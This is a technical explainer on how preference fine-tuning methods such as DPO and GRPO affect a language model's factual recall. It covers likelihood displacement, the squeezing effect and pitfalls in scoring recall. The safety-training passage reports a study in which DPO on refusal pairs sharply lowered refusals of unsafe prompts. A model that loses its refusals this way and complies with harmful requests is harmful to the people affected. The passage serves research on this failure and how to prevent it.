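# Why preference-based fine-tuning retains or forgets pretrained factual knowledge

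## What are preference-based fine-tuning and factual forgetting?

Preference-based fine-tuning is a late stage in training a chatbot. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers then adjust it using judgements, from people or other models, about which of several responses is better. Those judgements concern tone, length, helpfulness and safety as well as accuracy. Factual forgetting is the loss, during later training, of facts the model could state before.

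The same numbers, called weights, determine both which facts a language model states and how it phrases them. Fine-tuning changes these weights, so training aimed at phrasing could damage the model's factual knowledge, though it is less obvious whether it usually does. The 2023 paper *LIMA* proposed a "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and alignment mostly selects a format for using it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, accepts some of that intuition but argues that later training can change behaviour far more deeply than "superficial" suggests.

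### From pretraining to preferences

In pretraining, an optimiser adjusts the model's weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. The model learns facts in the process. For example, to predict text about American politics well, it has to give a high probability to the right names.

Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta with no later training, a sentence fragment about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned descendant of that model, replied in two sentences with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms. Both outputs contain the fact, but the text around it differs, which matters a good deal when scoring them.

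The first step after pretraining is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates given responses. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities the model assigns with those weights. The prompt is $x$, and $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ is the response tokens before it. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over it. If the next token in the training response is "George" and the model gives it a probability of 0.8, that token adds 0.22 to the loss; at a probability of 0.1, it adds 2.30. Pretraining uses the same formula on whole documents, whereas SFT normally counts only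 the response tokens.

SFT also takes smaller steps than pretraining, which is one reason to expect most facts to survive. Lambert cites the open model OLMo 2, whose peak learning rate (which controls the size of each adjustment) was $3\times10^{-4}$ in pretraining and $1\times10^{-5}$ in SFT, thirty times lower.

Preference training comes next, and its raw material is the preference pair: a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. For the 2006 question, both responses might name Bush, with the preferred one adding his dates in office. In the classic recipe, developers first fit a reward model, a second network that gives each response a score $r(x,y)$. They fit it so that the probability of a judge preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ equals $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry model of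 preference. The language model then trains towards

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The inner average is the expected reward of the model's own responses. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the one SFT produced. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for each unit of movement.

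*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) says the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. It does not list protecting facts as a purpose, so any protection is a side effect, and it applies only to the prompts in $\mathcal{D}$. If none of those prompts concerns American presidents, the penalty does not directly measure a change in the answer about 2006.

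### Online methods and DPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) pursue this objective through online reinforcement learning (online RL). In both, the current model writes responses, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and the update makes better-than-expected responses more probable and worse-than-expected ones less probable. PPO trains an additional network to estimate the expected score. GRPO instead uses the average score of several responses to the same prompt. If the model answers the 2006 question four times, naming Bush three times and Clinton once, and a checker awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.75. The update then raises the probability of the three correct answers and lowers that of the wrong one more strongly. Both methods also limit how far a single batch can shift the probability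 of a token. The KL penalty is optional in practice, and Lambert notes that many adaptations of these methods for training reasoning models switch it off.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works from stored pairs instead, with no separate reward model and no generation during training. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the objective above:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

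The best model multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one.

Suppose the reward favours full sentences but gives the same score to a sentence naming Bush and one naming Clinton. The formula then multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the odds between the two sentences stay where the reference model had them. In the ideal solution, a preference about style therefore does not change the odds between a right and a wrong name. Forgetting would have to come from a reward that scores the two names differently, or from real training departing from the ideal solution, for instance because an update made for one prompt alters weights used for another.

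To get from the solution to a loss, Rafailov and colleagues solve it for the reward. Write $\rho(y)$ for $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the factor by which training has multiplied the probability of response $y$. If the trained model is the ideal one, the reward of $y$ equals $\beta\log\rho(y)$ plus $\beta\log Z(x)$, a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. They put this into the Bradley–Terry formula. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains, as the loss for one preference pair, is

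$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

Training averages this loss over the dataset. Here $\log\rho(y_w)$ is the change in the preferred response's log-probability since the start of training, and $\log\rho(y_l)$ is the same for the rejected response. The margin is their difference before multiplication by $\beta$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. At the first step, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response's log-probability then rises by 2 and the rejected one's falls by 3, the margin is 5 and the loss falls to 0.47. But the margin and loss are the same if the preferred response's log-probability falls by 2 and the rejected one's falls by 7. This fall in the preferred response's log-probability is called likelihood displacement.

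The methods also differ in where the training responses come from. On-policy data are responses sampled from the model being trained, while off-policy data come from people, other models or a stored dataset. Lambert explains that reinforcement learning researchers reserve "on-policy" for text from the current version of the model, but people who work on preference training often extend the term to text from the checkpoint where that training began. DPO in its original form starts with pairs sampled from the reference model, so it is on-policy at most in the looser sense. In practice, developers often reuse other models' responses. For Olmo 3, one of Lambert's examples, the preferred responses came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model.

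Comparisons between SFT and online RL tend to mix this difference up with another one, which is whether the method learns from bad responses at all. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, separate the two:

| Method | Training responses | Pushes bad responses down? |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | off-policy | no |
| DPO on stored pairs | off-policy | yes |
| Rejection fine-tuning (sample, keep the correct answers, imitate them) | on-policy | no |
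| Online RL with GRPO | on-policy | yes |

### KL divergence in two directions

For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{y}P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical. Swapping them changes the result, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

Suppose that only two answers to the 2006 question are possible and that the reference model gives "Bush" and "Clinton" a probability of 0.5 each. After training, "Bush" has 0.01 and "Clinton" has 0.99. The divergence from the trained model to the reference, which the RL objective penalises, is $0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.5}+0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.5}=0.64$. The divergence from the reference to the trained model is $0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.01}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.99}=1.61$. If the probability of "Bush" falls further, to one in ten thousand, the first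 divergence rises only to 0.69, which is its upper limit in this example, while the second rises to 3.91 and has no upper limit.

The two directions differ because each weights outcomes by the first distribution's probabilities. The usual penalty puts the trained model first, so an answer that model has almost stopped giving hardly counts. The penalty is therefore large when the trained model starts producing text that the reference model gave a low probability, and fairly small when it stops producing something the reference model used to produce. When researchers report a correlation between KL divergence and forgetting, the direction and the prompts they measured it on both matter.

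KL divergence also doesn't account for meaning. If "Bush" and "Clinton" in the example were replaced with "George W. Bush" and a full sentence naming him, the figures would be the same, even though both answers state the same fact.

### How researchers test recall

Factual recall means producing a correct fact from the weights alone. The standard test is closed-book question answering, in which the model answers a short question without documents or a search tool. Four question sets are common in the literature. Natural Questions contains queries that people typed into Google, TriviaQA contains questions written by trivia enthusiasts, and PopQA covers facts about people, places and works, many of them obscure. The hardest is SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They wrote its 4,326 questions so that each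 has one indisputable answer that does not change with time. They kept a question only if two human trainers independently agreed on the answer and at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong.

The question sets differ greatly in difficulty for any one model. Yang and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.5% on TriviaQA, 30.2% on Natural Questions, 23.5% on PopQA and 5.4% on SimpleQA. A score that starts at 5% can't fall much further, so SimpleQA is a poor test of forgetting in small models.

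Some wrong answers concern facts that the model never learned, so they don't show forgetting. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a later benchmark, reduces this problem by accepting only questions whose answers Wikipedia supports, because models have probably met those facts in training. A stricter test of forgetting is to take the questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning and ask them again afterward. Overall accuracy can hide forgetting, because a model that scores 30% both before and after fine-tuning may have lost some facts and become able to state others.

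Scoring adds its own difficulties. Exact match gives credit only if the answer is the same string as the reference answer, though some implementations search for that string anywhere in the output. Word-level F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision (the share of the model's words that appear in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer) as $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. In the third approach, another language model reads the question, the reference and the answer, and assigns a grade. With "George W. Bush" as the reference, the three approaches treat some possible answers like this:

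| Answer | Exact match | Word-level F1 | Grade from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | 1 | 1.00 | correct |
| George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006. | 0 | 0.40 | correct |
| Jeb Bush | 0 | 0.40 | incorrect |
| I don't know. | 0 | 0.00 | not attempted |

Word-level F1 can give a correct answer written as a full sentence the same score as a wrong answer that names the person's brother. This is a serious weakness for studying preference training, which often makes answers longer. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) used word-level F1 on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, so its factual scores could reflect changes in answer length as well as recall.

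Grading by another model avoids most of this, but not all. Yang and colleagues compared their grader with human annotators on 200 outputs from before and after RL and found 92% agreement. Every disagreement was an answer that the annotators accepted and the grader rejected. Agreement rose from 89% before training to 95% after. The sample is small, but it suggests that a few points of a measured gain could come from answers becoming easier to grade.

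Graders also treat incomplete answers differently. If a question asks for a full date and the model gives only the correct year, the answer is "not attempted" under Wei and colleagues' definitions, because it is incomplete but contradicts nothing. The grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving information from a model's context into its weights, counts incomplete answers as incorrect. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), another recall benchmark, has a separate "partially correct" grade for accurate answers at the wrong level of detail. Reference answers also contain mistakes. Wei and colleagues put SimpleQA's error rate at about 3%, and *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, was released partly because of wrong reference answers.

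Several familiar tests do not measure recall in this sense. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, shows the model four options, so it rewards recognition, and blind guessing earns 25%. Evaluators can score it by comparing the probabilities of the four letters, without asking for a written answer. Some questions in this style need calculation, such as finding the hypotenuse of a triangle. Reading comprehension tests put the answer in a passage in the prompt, and translation tests supply the content in the source sentence. A model could get worse at all three kinds of test and still recall who was president in 2006, or forget that fact without its scores on these tests falling.

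### Four ways to stop giving the right answer

Suppose a model answered the 2006 question correctly before preference training and gets no credit for it afterwards. The fact may have been erased, meaning that the weights no longer hold it and that no rewording, repeated sampling or light retraining on *other* facts will bring it back. Retraining on the same fact can't test for this, since it could teach the model the answer again. Erasure is hard to establish because the evidence for it consists of failed attempts to recover the fact.

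Alternatively, the weights may still hold the fact even though the model seldom produces it. Most evaluations use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. If the probability of "Bush" falls from 60% to 5% and "Clinton" takes the lead, the model will answer "Clinton" every time under greedy decoding, and the fact will appear completely lost. But "Bush" would still appear about six times in 128 random samples. Yang and colleagues measure how accessible a fact is by counting correct answers in 128 samples, but they caution that this count does not establish whether the fact is stored. Researchers call a drop in performance spurious forgetting if the knowledge remains and can be recovered.

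The answer's format may have changed while its content stayed the same, as in the second row of the scoring table. Lambert warns that a formatting mismatch can lower a model's score from 60% to nearly zero. Format differences can also favor the fine-tuned model. The Llama base model's rambling continuation would fail a strict exact match even though it contains Bush's name, so a tuned model's tidier answers can raise its score relative to the base model's and mask a real loss of knowledge.

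Finally, the model may decline to answer. Preference training often rewards admitting uncertainty, and models differ widely in how often they decline. In the 2024 results of Wei and colleagues, GPT-4o declined 1% of SimpleQA questions and got 38.2% of all questions right, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35% and got 28.9% right. But Claude was more accurate on the questions it attempted, at 44.5% compared with 38.6% for GPT-4o. If fine-tuning changed a single model's results from GPT-4o's to Claude's, its overall accuracy would drop by about nine points, but that drop alone would not show that it had lost any facts. Accuracy on attempted questions can also mislead, because a model can raise it by skipping the questions it finds hard. Requiring a best guess on every question, before and after training, gives a cleaner comparison.

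The word "memorisation" can also cause confusion because researchers use it in three senses. In work on privacy and copyright, it usually means verbatim memorisation, where a model reproduces a stretch of training text word for word. Researchers test for this by giving the model the start of a document and checking the continuation. Shi and colleagues use the word for factual recall, which they measure with question answering. Yang and colleagues use it for learning the answers in the fine-tuning set, which they exclude from their tests. A model can name the president in 2006 without being able to recite any article about him, and training that suppresses recitation does not necessarily remove its knowledge of the name.

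## Why does the likelihood of preferred responses often fall during training?

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall substantially while the preferred response becomes much less likely. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training moves the log-probability of the preferred response from −20 to −24 and that of the rejected response from −22 to −40. The changes are −4 and −18, so the margin is $-4-(-18)=14$. The loss falls from $-\log\sigma(0)=0.693$ to $-\log\sigma(1.4)=0.220$, but the preferred response is now $e^4\approx 55$ times less likely than at the start.

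The formula permits likelihood displacement but doesn't explain why it happens so often in real training. Several groups had already reported the fall when *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named it and analysed its causes. *ACPO* (2026), which applies DPO to models that process images as well as text, still reports that the preferred response's log-probability rises briefly and then declines for the rest of training.

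### One gradient step

Write $m$ for the margin, $g_w$ for the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ and $g_l$ for the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. Each gradient is the direction in weight space that raises the response's log-probability fastest. A small training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(g_w-g_l\big)$$

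The step moves towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one, with equal weight on both. The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ shrinks as the margin grows. In the example above, it falls from 0.05 to 0.02, so the updates get weaker but do not stop.

To see what this does to the preferred response, multiply the step by $g_w$:

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

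The first term in the last bracket raises the likelihood of the preferred response, as intended. The second is a side effect of lowering the likelihood of the rejected response, which arises because both responses depend on the same weights. If $g_w\cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$, the preferred response becomes less likely.

For example, suppose a model has only two weights, with $g_w=(1,0)$ and $g_l=(2,1)$. Up to a common factor, the log-likelihood of the preferred response changes by $1-2=-1$ and that of the rejected one by $2-5=-3$. Both fall, but the margin between them grows by 2.

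Displacement thus requires the two responses' gradients to overlap, and the rejected response's gradient must be larger along the shared direction. A response's gradient can be larger because the response is longer, so more tokens contribute, or because the model gives it a low probability. A token with a probability of 0.9 produces an error signal of 0.1, whereas one with a probability of 0.01 produces 0.99. SFT on the preferred responses makes them more likely and so shrinks their gradients. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) confirmed that the likelihood of preferred responses falls more steeply under DPO after a longer SFT stage, which fits this explanation.

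The likelihood of the preferred response does not always fall. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes single updates on single pairs that made the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. The updates also made responses with similar meanings more likely, and the paper suggests that such spillover between the many pairs in a real dataset may contribute to displacement.

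### Similar responses

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur even when training uses a single prompt and one-token answers. In each run, they asked the model whether it agreed with a statement and trained it on one preferred and one rejected answer. The preferred token lost probability in every run. The table gives some of their results, averaged over ten prompts, at the point where the preferred token's probability had fallen furthest.

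| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure"; Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space; Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of "no"; yes, Yeah |

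The first row shows what Razin and colleagues call benign displacement. "Yes" with a space before it is a different token from "Yes" without one, so the preferred token could lose nearly all its probability while the answer stayed the same. The other rows include catastrophic displacement, where probability moves to a response with a different or opposite meaning. For example, training a model to say "No" rather than "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes".

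Their explanation uses the vector that a model stores for each output token. After a DPO step on one-token responses, the tokens that gain most are those whose vectors point in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the subtraction removes much of what their vectors share. The remaining vector can be almost at right angles to the vector for "No", so the tokens that gain most need not be similar in meaning to "No".

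For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. A hidden embedding is the vector that the network computes from the text so far, just before it turns that vector into probabilities for the next token. If $H_w$ is the sum of these vectors over the preferred response and $H_l$ the sum over the rejected one, then

$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

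This is the condition from the gradient step with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall.

To test this prediction, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, by CHES score and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. As predicted, the likelihood of preferred responses fell further in subsets with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring subsets. Earlier work had proposed edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, as the warning sign, but it did not predict the fall. What matters is therefore how similar the two responses are in a particular model's internal representations, and responses that look quite different on the page can still have a high score. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still gives this explanation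 of displacement.

The most serious case was in safety training, where Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from the model itself and labeled refusals as preferred over compliance. The models already refused often, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. After DPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 33.4% of the training prompts, down from 74.4%, and Gemma 2B IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop.

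### The squeezing effect

When both responses in a pair become less likely, some other text must become more likely, because the probabilities sum to one. To find that text, Ren and Sutherland trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked many kinds of response to 500 of the prompts, including rephrasings by ChatGPT. Every kind they tracked became less likely during DPO. Rephrasings of the preferred response lost probability faster than the preferred response itself, presumably because DPO did not directly raise their probability.

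The tokens that the model already rated highest gained probability. Ren and Sutherland took the model's most probable next token at each position in the preferred response and summed the log-probabilities of these tokens. The average sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data). For comparison, SFT raised the log-probability of the preferred responses from about −130 to −90.

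Ren and Sutherland explain this with the squeezing effect. Lowering the score of one token raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the leading token gains most. Take the first word of an answer to the question about who was president in 2006. The preferred response starts with "George" and the rejected one with "Well". One large step, in a simplified model that adjusts only the scores of these four words, gives:

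| First word | Before | After pushing "Well" down | After also pushing "George" up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 70% | 81% | 53% |
| George | 20% | 14% | 41% |
| In | 8% | 5% | 6% |
| Well | 2% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

In the third column, "Well" has lost less than two percentage points, while "George" has lost six and "The" has gained eleven. The effect is strongest when the rejected token was already unlikely, which is common when people or other models wrote the responses.

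The last column illustrates an objection from Razin and colleagues. DPO pushes the preferred response up as well as pushing the rejected one down, and in this simple setting the side effects of the two pushes on the other words cancel exactly. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden embedding stays fixed and each response is a single token, the preferred token never loses probability. Squeezing therefore can't explain displacement unless the hidden embeddings also change.

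Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that real training is more complicated than their one-token analysis, and the final version of their paper describes the two sets of conclusions as compatible. That seems right if they explain different things. Overlap between the responses explains why the preferred one becomes less likely, and squeezing helps explain which text becomes more likely. Later work often combines the two explanations. For example, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats them as two names for one phenomenon and traces it to errors that grow quickly in directions where the loss is sharply curved.

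Researchers agree more about the downward push itself. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes squeezing to "easy" rejected responses, on which the loss is already small but the push remains large and noisy, and argues that the problem is not inherent to preference training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that GRPO and methods for deliberately removing knowledge also push responses down, so the effect is not limited to DPO.

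### The 3D-properties

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe the same decline as a sequence. First, the probability of the rejected response drops drastically. Training is then reduced to suppressing that response and has little influence on the preferred one. Finally, probability spreads to responses that don't appear in the preference data.

They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities themselves. The gradient for the rejected response is $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ times as large as the gradient for the preferred one. If the preferred response has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.001, the ratio is 400. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, its gradient grows without limit and the preferred response's gradient approaches zero.

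This imbalance arises partly because the gradients are taken with respect to probabilities. With respect to log-probabilities, the two gradients are always equal in size, as the weight update above shows. So the argument explains why the rejected response's likelihood can fall so far, but it doesn't show that the preferred response's likelihood must fall too. To explain that second fall, Yan and colleagues rely on the tokens and patterns that the two responses share, so their account is close to that of Razin and colleagues.

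In a test on a very small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, the preferred responses gained probability early on, then lost it as the rejected ones approached zero, while responses outside the data gained probability. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) reports a similar order in DPO for out-of-distribution targets, where the push towards preferred responses dominates early and the push against rejected ones dominates later.

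If unlikely rejected responses cause the trouble, on-policy data should reduce it. Yan and colleagues checked this on mathematics problems with two Baichuan2 models. The figures are the share of answers to which GPT-4 gave full marks:

| Model | Before DPO | Both responses on-policy | Both responses off-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 13B | 32.2% | 37.1% | 26.8% |
| Baichuan2 33B | 44.5% | 47.5% | 46.6% |

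On-policy pairs did better in both models, by ten points in the smaller model but only one in the larger, and the likelihood of rejected responses fell most slowly with them. But on-policy data don't guarantee good results, since the pairs that caused the collapse in refusals also came from the model being trained.

### Holding the preferred likelihood up

The simplest remedy adds the SFT loss on the preferred response, known as the negative log-likelihood (NLL) term:

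$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO+NLL}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how heavily the loss penalises a fall in the preferred response's log-probability. In the opening example, the DPO loss fell by 0.47 while the preferred log-probability fell by 4. With $\alpha=1$, the total loss rises from 20.7 to 24.2, so the change no longer reduces the loss that training minimises. With $\alpha=0.1$, the total still falls, from 2.69 to 2.62. The two effects cancel when $\alpha$ is about 0.12. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found the extra term "crucial" when they trained models on competing chains of reasoning.

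Pal and colleagues proposed a more selective remedy in 2024, called DPO-Positive. It adds a penalty only when the preferred response is less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)-\lambda\max(0,\,-\log\rho(y_w))\big]\Big)$$

According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), Pal and colleagues used values of $\lambda$ from 5 to 500. At $\lambda=5$, the opening example incurs a penalty of 20, which reduces the margin from 14 to −6, so the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.04 instead of falling. A large enough drop in the rejected response can still outweigh the penalty. If the rejected response's log-probability fell to −50 instead of −40, the loss would be 0.51, below its starting value, even though the preferred response would still be 55 times less likely than at the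 start of training.

In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) examined both remedies in a deliberately extreme test, training a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 epochs on a small part of UltraFeedback. Under plain DPO, the likelihoods of both the preferred and rejected responses fell. Both remedies made the preferred response more likely, but the NLL term pushed its probability towards 100% and took the model far from the reference model, because the DPO part of the update shrinks as the margin grows while the NLL part keeps its full weight. With the common settings $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, the NLL part pushes the preferred response at least ten times as hard as the DPO part.

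Cho and colleagues propose a third method, Bounded DPO. Its loss replaces the trained model's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of that probability and the reference model's. The mixture cannot reach zero, so suppressing the rejected response can lower the loss only so far. They prove for a single pair that the preferred response keeps at least half its original probability if the mixture is equal and the loss falls at every step.

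Their benchmark scores are a useful check on how much this matters. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Method | IFEval, Qwen 0.5B | IFEval, Qwen 7B | GSM8K, Qwen 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| DPO with NLL term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

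The differences are small, and Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once. DPO-Positive was no better than plain DPO on the larger model, and DPO with the NLL term was slightly worse than plain DPO on GSM8K. Preventing displacement did not reliably make the models better at these tasks.

Some methods can also keep the likelihood from falling without changing the loss. Razin and colleagues found that the NLL term stopped the collapse in refusals, but that removing pairs with similar responses raised the refusal rate further. Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began to lower their likelihood. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's answers were rated better than those of a model trained with the standard recipe in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those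 judged by Claude 3.

### What a fall means for facts

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a fall in the total doesn't show whether the model has lost a fact. Suppose the preferred response is "George W. Bush was president in 2006." After training, the model usually starts with "The president in 2006 was" and then gives the same name, so the probability of opening with "George" drops from 55% to 1%. The preferred response becomes 55 times less likely, but the model has kept the fact. Now suppose the preferred response starts "The president in 2006 was George", and the probability of "George" drops from 55% to 1% because "Bill" has replaced it. The total falls by the same amount, but the model now gives the wrong answer.

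Recall depends on the combined probability of every response that states the fact, while displacement is a fall in the probability of just one of them. That response may be very unlikely even before training. If its log-probability is −20, the model would produce that exact text about twice in a billion samples. A fall in the probability of a one-word answer is more informative about recall, because there are fewer other ways to say the same thing. Even so, Llama 3 8B still agreed after it had almost stopped producing one form of "Yes".

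However, the rephrasings that Ren and Sutherland tracked also lost probability, and some of the probability that Razin and colleagues traced went to opposite answers, so we can't assume that the lost probability usually goes to harmless paraphrases. Razin and colleagues also note that where only a few responses are correct, as in mathematics, almost any displacement is harmful. Questions of fact also have few correct answers, though each can be phrased in many ways.

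Likelihood displacement, like the KL penalty, concerns only the prompts in the preference data, so it doesn't directly show whether the model can still recall who was president in 2006. The experiments above measured refusals, instruction following, mathematics and judges' preferences, but not closed-book recall. Shi and colleagues did compare closed-book recall with the likelihood of preferred responses.

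## Does a higher likelihood of preferred responses predict better recall of facts?

The main evidence that it does comes from one set of experiments published in 2024 by Shi and colleagues, of University College London and the AI company Cohere. They trained two language models with three preference methods and tracked the likelihood of preferred responses during training. Checkpoints with a higher likelihood also scored higher on closed-book questions. But the scoring favoured short answers, and the settings that changed the likelihood probably also changed how far training moved the model from its starting point. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that keeping that likelihood high helps a model retain facts.

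### How Shi and colleagues measured likelihood and recall

The two models were Command R 7B and Command R 35B, which Cohere had already trained to follow instructions. Shi and colleagues trained them on 62,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback and, separately, on a private dataset of more than 100,000 pairs. The private data included conversations in several languages, code, safety prompts and requests for answers of a particular length. Each run made at most one pass through its data.

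They compared three losses, each at six settings. One was DPO, with different values of $\beta$. Another was identity preference optimisation (IPO), whose loss for a pair with margin $m$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(\tau m-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

This loss is zero when the margin equals $1/(2\tau)$ and grows again if the margin goes past that value. With $\tau=0.1$ the target margin is 5, and with $\tau=0.01$ it is 50. The last was a hinge loss:

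$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}=\max\!\left(0,\;1-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)+\alpha\log\!\left(1+e^{\,1-\log\rho(y_w)}\right)$$

The first part of the loss reaches zero once the log-probability of the preferred response exceeds that of the rejected one by 1. The second part shrinks as the preferred response becomes more likely than it was under the reference model, so a larger $\alpha$ does more to keep that likelihood from falling.

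To measure likelihood, Shi and colleagues averaged the per-token log-probability of the preferred responses in held-out preference pairs (647 pairs for UltraFeedback). An average of −1.0 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 37%, and −1.5 to about 22%. Over a 300-token response, that gap of 0.5 per token adds up to 150 in total log-probability.

The recall test used 3,610 questions from Natural Questions and 7,993 from TriviaQA, with greedy decoding and word-level F1 scoring. The likelihood of preferred responses and the factual scores therefore come from different prompts. If the two are linked, either training on preference prompts changes weights that the model also uses to answer factual questions, or both depend on something else about the run, such as how long it lasted.

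Each model answered 433 prompts that tested general quality, including coding tasks, reasoning questions and requests for text of a set length. A private reward model gave a score of $r_v$ to the trained model's answer and $r_c$ to a competitor's. The "win probability" is $\sigma(r_v-r_c)$, so an answer that scores one point higher than the competitor's has a win probability of 73%. This is only an estimate of what people would prefer, because no people judged the answers.

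### Open-ended answers were best at middling likelihoods

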